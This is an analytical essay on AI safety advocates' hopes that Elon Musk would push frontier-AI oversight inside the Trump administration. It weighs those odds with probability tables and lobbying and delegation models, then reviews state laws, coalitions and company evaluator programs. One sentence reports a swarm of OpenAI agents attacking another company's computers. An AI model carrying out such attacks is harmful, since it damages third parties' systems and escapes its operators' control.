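| Premise | Chance | Chance of success if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.9 | 4.0% |
| Priority | 0.4 | 9.0% |
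| Access on the subject | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| Asking for the right policy | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| Winning | 0.4 | 9.0% |

The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.036, or 3.6%. Making Musk's belief certain raises it only to 4%, because that premise was already the most likely of the five, at 0.9. Doubling the chance that he makes the subject a priority, from 0.4 to 0.8, doubles the result to 7.2%.

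Much of the evidence people cited in Musk's favor in 2024, such as his decade of speeches and his warnings to his own staff, concerned his belief that AI is dangerous. More such evidence would hardly have raised the odds that he would help. His endorsement of SB 1047, the California safety bill, was more useful because it also indicated what he might ask for.

The result depends on the guesses. For the hope to have had even odds, each of the five chances would have had to be about 87%. The calculation also treats belief as yes or no, but someone who is very frightened of AI is more likely to make it a priority, so strong evidence of fear could reasonably raise two of the figures. Musk's own odds of 10 to 20% made that inference tempting, since most people would expect a man who believed them to drop everything else, but he took on the federal budget.

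### What political science says about allies

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on politicians who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that they do this to help allies pursue shared aims, rather than to buy votes or change minds. A member of Congress cares about many issues and has too little time and staff for all of them. A lobbyist who shares one of her aims supplies research, political intelligence and labor, and she then does more to pursue it.

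Such help can end up serving other priorities if the ally is only half interested in the issue. Suppose a lobbyist saves a legislator ten hours by writing a speech she had already decided to give, and she can use those hours for anything. In Hall and Deardorff's model, she divides the extra effort in about the same proportions as before, so an issue that gets a tenth of her effort will get about one of the ten hours. In their own example, the ally uses most of the help on other priorities, even though the help concerned only the shared issue.

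Hall and Deardorff's model therefore predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most. They measure an ally's strength by how much progress on other issues she would give up for progress on the lobbyist's issue, not by agreement alone. By this measure Musk was a weak ally in government, because he gave up nothing visible for AI safety and kept his attention on DOGE and his companies.

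A group can reduce the leak by offering help that is useful only if the ally also works on the issue, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. For example, a lobbyist's idea for an amendment benefits a legislator only if the legislator assigns an aide to work on it. The November 2024 petition for Musk offered him praise and support for a White House job, with no conditions beyond a proposal for managing his conflicts of interest. A finished draft of an order restoring the reports on frontier models, ready for Musk to hand to Trump, would have been closer to a matching grant. Safety advocates may have given him something like that in private, but they did not do so in their public campaign.

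The same research contains a good argument for courting Musk. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to favor allies who achieve more with the same effort, such as committee leaders. An hour of Musk's time with Trump might have done as much for the movement as months of work by a friendly member of Congress, but only if Musk spent it on oversight of frontier AI.

The theory fits Musk imperfectly. It describes legislators who lack staff, whereas Musk could hire as many researchers as he liked but lacked attention, which no advocacy group could give him. Hall and Deardorff also assume that the lobbyist and the ally want the same result, though they acknowledge that problems may arise when the two share an aim but prefer different policies. A commercial interest makes such disagreement more likely, since an ally who owns an AI company may sincerely want AI to be safe and still prefer rules that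 burden others.

In research on delegation, the standard advice for a person with authority is to delegate it to the agent whose views are closest to their own. This is called the ally principle. Jo (2010) explains in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that the principle holds in the usual models when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their views. It can fail when they differ in ability or lack information, a finding Jo credits to work that includes *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004).

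Jo's own model adds another way for it to fail, because authority usually goes to an organization with people who disagree. A subordinate makes the first choice of policy, and the boss can overrule it only at some cost in time and effort. Imagine policies as points on a line:

- The person delegating wants policy 0, and the subordinate wants policy 5.
- Overruling the subordinate costs the boss as much as accepting a policy 3 steps away from what the boss wants.
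- If the boss also wants 0, the subordinate chooses 3 and the boss lets it stand.
- If the boss wants −3, the subordinate has to choose 0 to avoid being overruled.

The boss who disagrees with the person delegating gives her exactly what she wanted, while her perfect ally gives her a worse result. Empirical tests of the ally principle have also had mixed results. Jo reports that Epstein and O'Halloran found Congress delegated less when the other party held the presidency, as the principle suggests, while Volden found no such pattern in state welfare programs.

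The episode suggests that safety advocates should judge how close an insider is to them by the policies that person would choose. Musk's estimate of the danger was close to theirs, but the rules he would accept also depended on how they would affect xAI. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried mainly about hacking and was further from the advocates in his beliefs, but he did more than Musk for pre-release testing of models.

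The comparison with delegation also shows how weak the advocates' position was. In these models, the person delegating decides who gets the authority. Musk got his authority from Trump. The advocates could not revoke it, and they could not instruct or reward Musk, so they had no way to correct him when his interests diverged from theirs.

### The case for having tried

The advocates have a good defense, because Max Tegmark's remark in Lisbon and the petition by Americans for Responsible Innovation both took little effort, and a small chance of a large gain can justify that effort.

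The petition added less than 3.6 percentage points to the chance of success, though, because Musk might have acted without any encouragement. Suppose it raised the chance that he would make AI safety a priority from 40% to 42%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the chance of success rises from 3.6% to 3.78%, a gain of 0.18 percentage points. The petition was then worth running if success would have been worth more than about 560 times its cost. Anyone who thinks frontier oversight might help prevent human extinction will value success at far more than that. But nearly any cheap action would pass the same test, so the harder question is what else the same people could have done that month.

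A single failure also can't refute a strategy. Suppose one person thinks that courting insiders works 20% of the time and another thinks it works 4% of the time. The first person expected an 80% chance of failure and the second expected 96%, so a failure favors the second view by only 0.96 / 0.80, or 1.2 to 1. The way the hope failed is more informative. Musk didn't make AI safety a priority, so the hope failed before Trump's other advisers had a chance to defeat it.

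Relying on a sympathetic insider has worked elsewhere. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in 2025 that repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates led Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found the first government AI safety institute and hold an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Unlike Musk, Sunak led a government, so he did not need access to anyone above him or have to win an argument in front of a president. He also had no AI company to protect.

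### What it cost

Advocates lost little time on the petition itself, because Trump gave Musk the DOGE job within days. Waiting for Musk may have done more harm. Trump chose his AI team in December 2024, and in January Transformer was still urging Musk to get people who took catastrophic risk seriously into the administration, though it admitted that undoing the appointments would be difficult by then. If advocates relied on Musk to propose names during those weeks, they missed their best opportunity. There is no public record of how hard they tried on their own.

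AI safety advocates lent Musk credibility. Americans for Responsible Innovation's petition and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter both praised him warmly. Such praise can help a company look responsible, and it is awkward to withdraw. By 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation was opposing xAI in court, but a reporter or a rival could still quote its petition.

The last risk was political. Leicht thought in 2025 that Republicans already connected AI safety with Biden enough to punish it, while Democrats did not care about it enough to defend it. An association with Musk could have helped with Republicans for a few months, but after he and Trump fell out in June 2025, a group known mainly as Musk's ally would have had trouble with both parties. This seems mostly not to have happened, because most of the groups kept their distance from DOGE and worked with other people as well.

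### What safety writers concluded

The first writers to look back thought people had paid too little attention to Trump himself. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, a spring 2025 post on a forum for effective altruists, reviewed three essays that had supported Trump before the election. One of the three writers, Richard Ngo, had hoped that technology leaders such as Musk would reinvigorate Washington. The post said this looked "more like wishcasting in hindsight". It concluded that the three writers had generally given too much weight to the Republican Party's habits and too little to Trump's character. People who studied Musk's beliefs in November 2024 made a similar mistake, because Trump would make the decisions.

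Leicht went further in a 2025 essay, arguing that taking experts to see powerful people had stopped working. In 2023, he wrote, politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and wanted someone to explain it, but by 2025 they thought they understood it. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, so the expert no longer seemed neutral.

He thought the movement needed some other kind of leverage but had none. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank AI among the issues they cared about most, the same gap as the one between Musk's beliefs and his priorities. No party had made AI safety part of its platform, and the movement's demands required too much political capital for Congress to pass them quietly.

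Leicht also warned the movement not to rename safety as "security" while keeping the same agenda, because officials would notice. He was partly wrong, since the government's testing institute dropped "safety" from its name that June and kept most of its work.

A year later, the news seemed to favor a different explanation. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, published after Trump signed the June 2026 order, argued that the models' abilities had mattered more than anything the accelerationists could do, even with direct access to the president. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that the government had to respond. Transformer noted that Senator Ted Cruz, long dismissive of AI risk, was now asking Congress to "address catastrophic risk". If this is right, both the hope in Musk and the fear of his opponents gave too much weight to who was talking to Trump.

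CSIS, a Washington think tank, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same order. Its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, whose full title adds that accelerationists "Still Rule the Roost", argued that the administration felt it had to show some action but had little desire to regulate.

The two readings are compatible. Mythos explains why there was an order at all, and the people around Trump help explain why it was so mild. But "inevitable" is too strong, because alarming events give officials an argument and someone still has to persuade the president. In September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers, Trump called AI risks a hoax.

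Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a technical community that raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. Musk would have been a way around building that coalition, since a movement with an ally close to the president needs fewer supporters elsewhere.

Leicht's later essay, *The Flood*, warns against replacing one gamble with another. In mid-2026, many employees of AI companies were about to become rich as those companies went public, and some wanted to spend the money on safety politics. Leicht worried that it would go to a handful of groups with the same tactics and the same allies. He wanted many separate organizations that could talk to candidates of every kind. He thought some waste and conflict between them was acceptable if it meant not depending on a single plan.

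### Other routes

State laws have produced the most binding rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an industry news report, describes the New York and California laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
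| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

Unlike Biden's order, these laws require companies to publish their safety plans, and a president cannot repeal them. They are still modest. New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company it covers.

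In 2025 Leicht had advised the movement against state legislation because he thought it would bring little safety and a lot of resentment. He was right about the resentment, since Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December. But the laws proved more useful than he expected, because without them safety advocates would have had much less to offer in exchange for federal regulation. In *The Flood* he described the Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 300 pages by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would copy the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce and give the government's testing institute more support. In return, companies would get federal preemption, with Congress overriding many state laws on AI development.

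State laws depend on insiders too. A governor can veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047 in 2024, though he signed the milder SB 53 a year later. But campaigners can try in 50 states, and a refusal in one doesn't prevent a law in another.

Broad coalitions with conservatives have been much more successful at blocking measures than at getting new federal rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht described the alliance behind that fight as almost impossibly broad, with members who would have fit in at a Democratic convention or at Breitbart, the right-wing news site. But when Steve Bannon and other conservatives asked Trump for mandatory testing in May 2026, he signed something far weaker.

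A broad coalition is better able to block a bill, but its members find it harder to agree on one. Prominent safety groups rejected the Trahan-Obernolte draft because it would preempt state laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought that many of the groups' partners, such as unions and child safety campaigners, would never give up state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. The safety groups were betting that a better deal would come later. They may be right, but if AI improves as fast as they expect, delay will especially hurt their cause.

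Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Kahn that support for rules was hardening on both the left and the right, and that Mythos would be only the first model of its kind. But public support has not yet won elections. Leicht reported that Alex Bores, a state legislator and safety champion, lost a 2026 New York congressional primary despite about $19 million in backing.

Officials secured the June 2026 order, which expanded the voluntary testing of frontier models that the Commerce Department had already arranged with companies. Most of those who pushed for it were political appointees. Career staff at the testing institute did much of the technical work, but the White House restricted what they could publish. The appointees were also insiders, but protecting banks and government networks was part of their job, so they had a reason to act whether or not any advocate asked them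 to.

Relying on a sympathetic insider is fragile because officials leave, as Wiles did, and because Trump can change his mind after a phone call. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that as long as this was true, stable AI policy would have to come from Congress. Technology companies also found access unreliable, having donated heavily to Trump in the hope that he would leave AI alone. By June 2026, after the export controls on Anthropic, some executives were telling Politico that his improvised oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*).

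Leaders of AI companies are sympathetic insiders with commercial interests, much like Musk, but unlike him they can carry out some of their promises without persuading Trump. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, for example, have begun to admit outside evaluators, as they promised in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements covering four outside organizations.

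Musk could have done the same at xAI at any time since 2023, without Trump's help. The companies that have done it can stop, and their promises don't bind anyone else. One reason for them to continue is that they depend on employees who are hard to replace. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).
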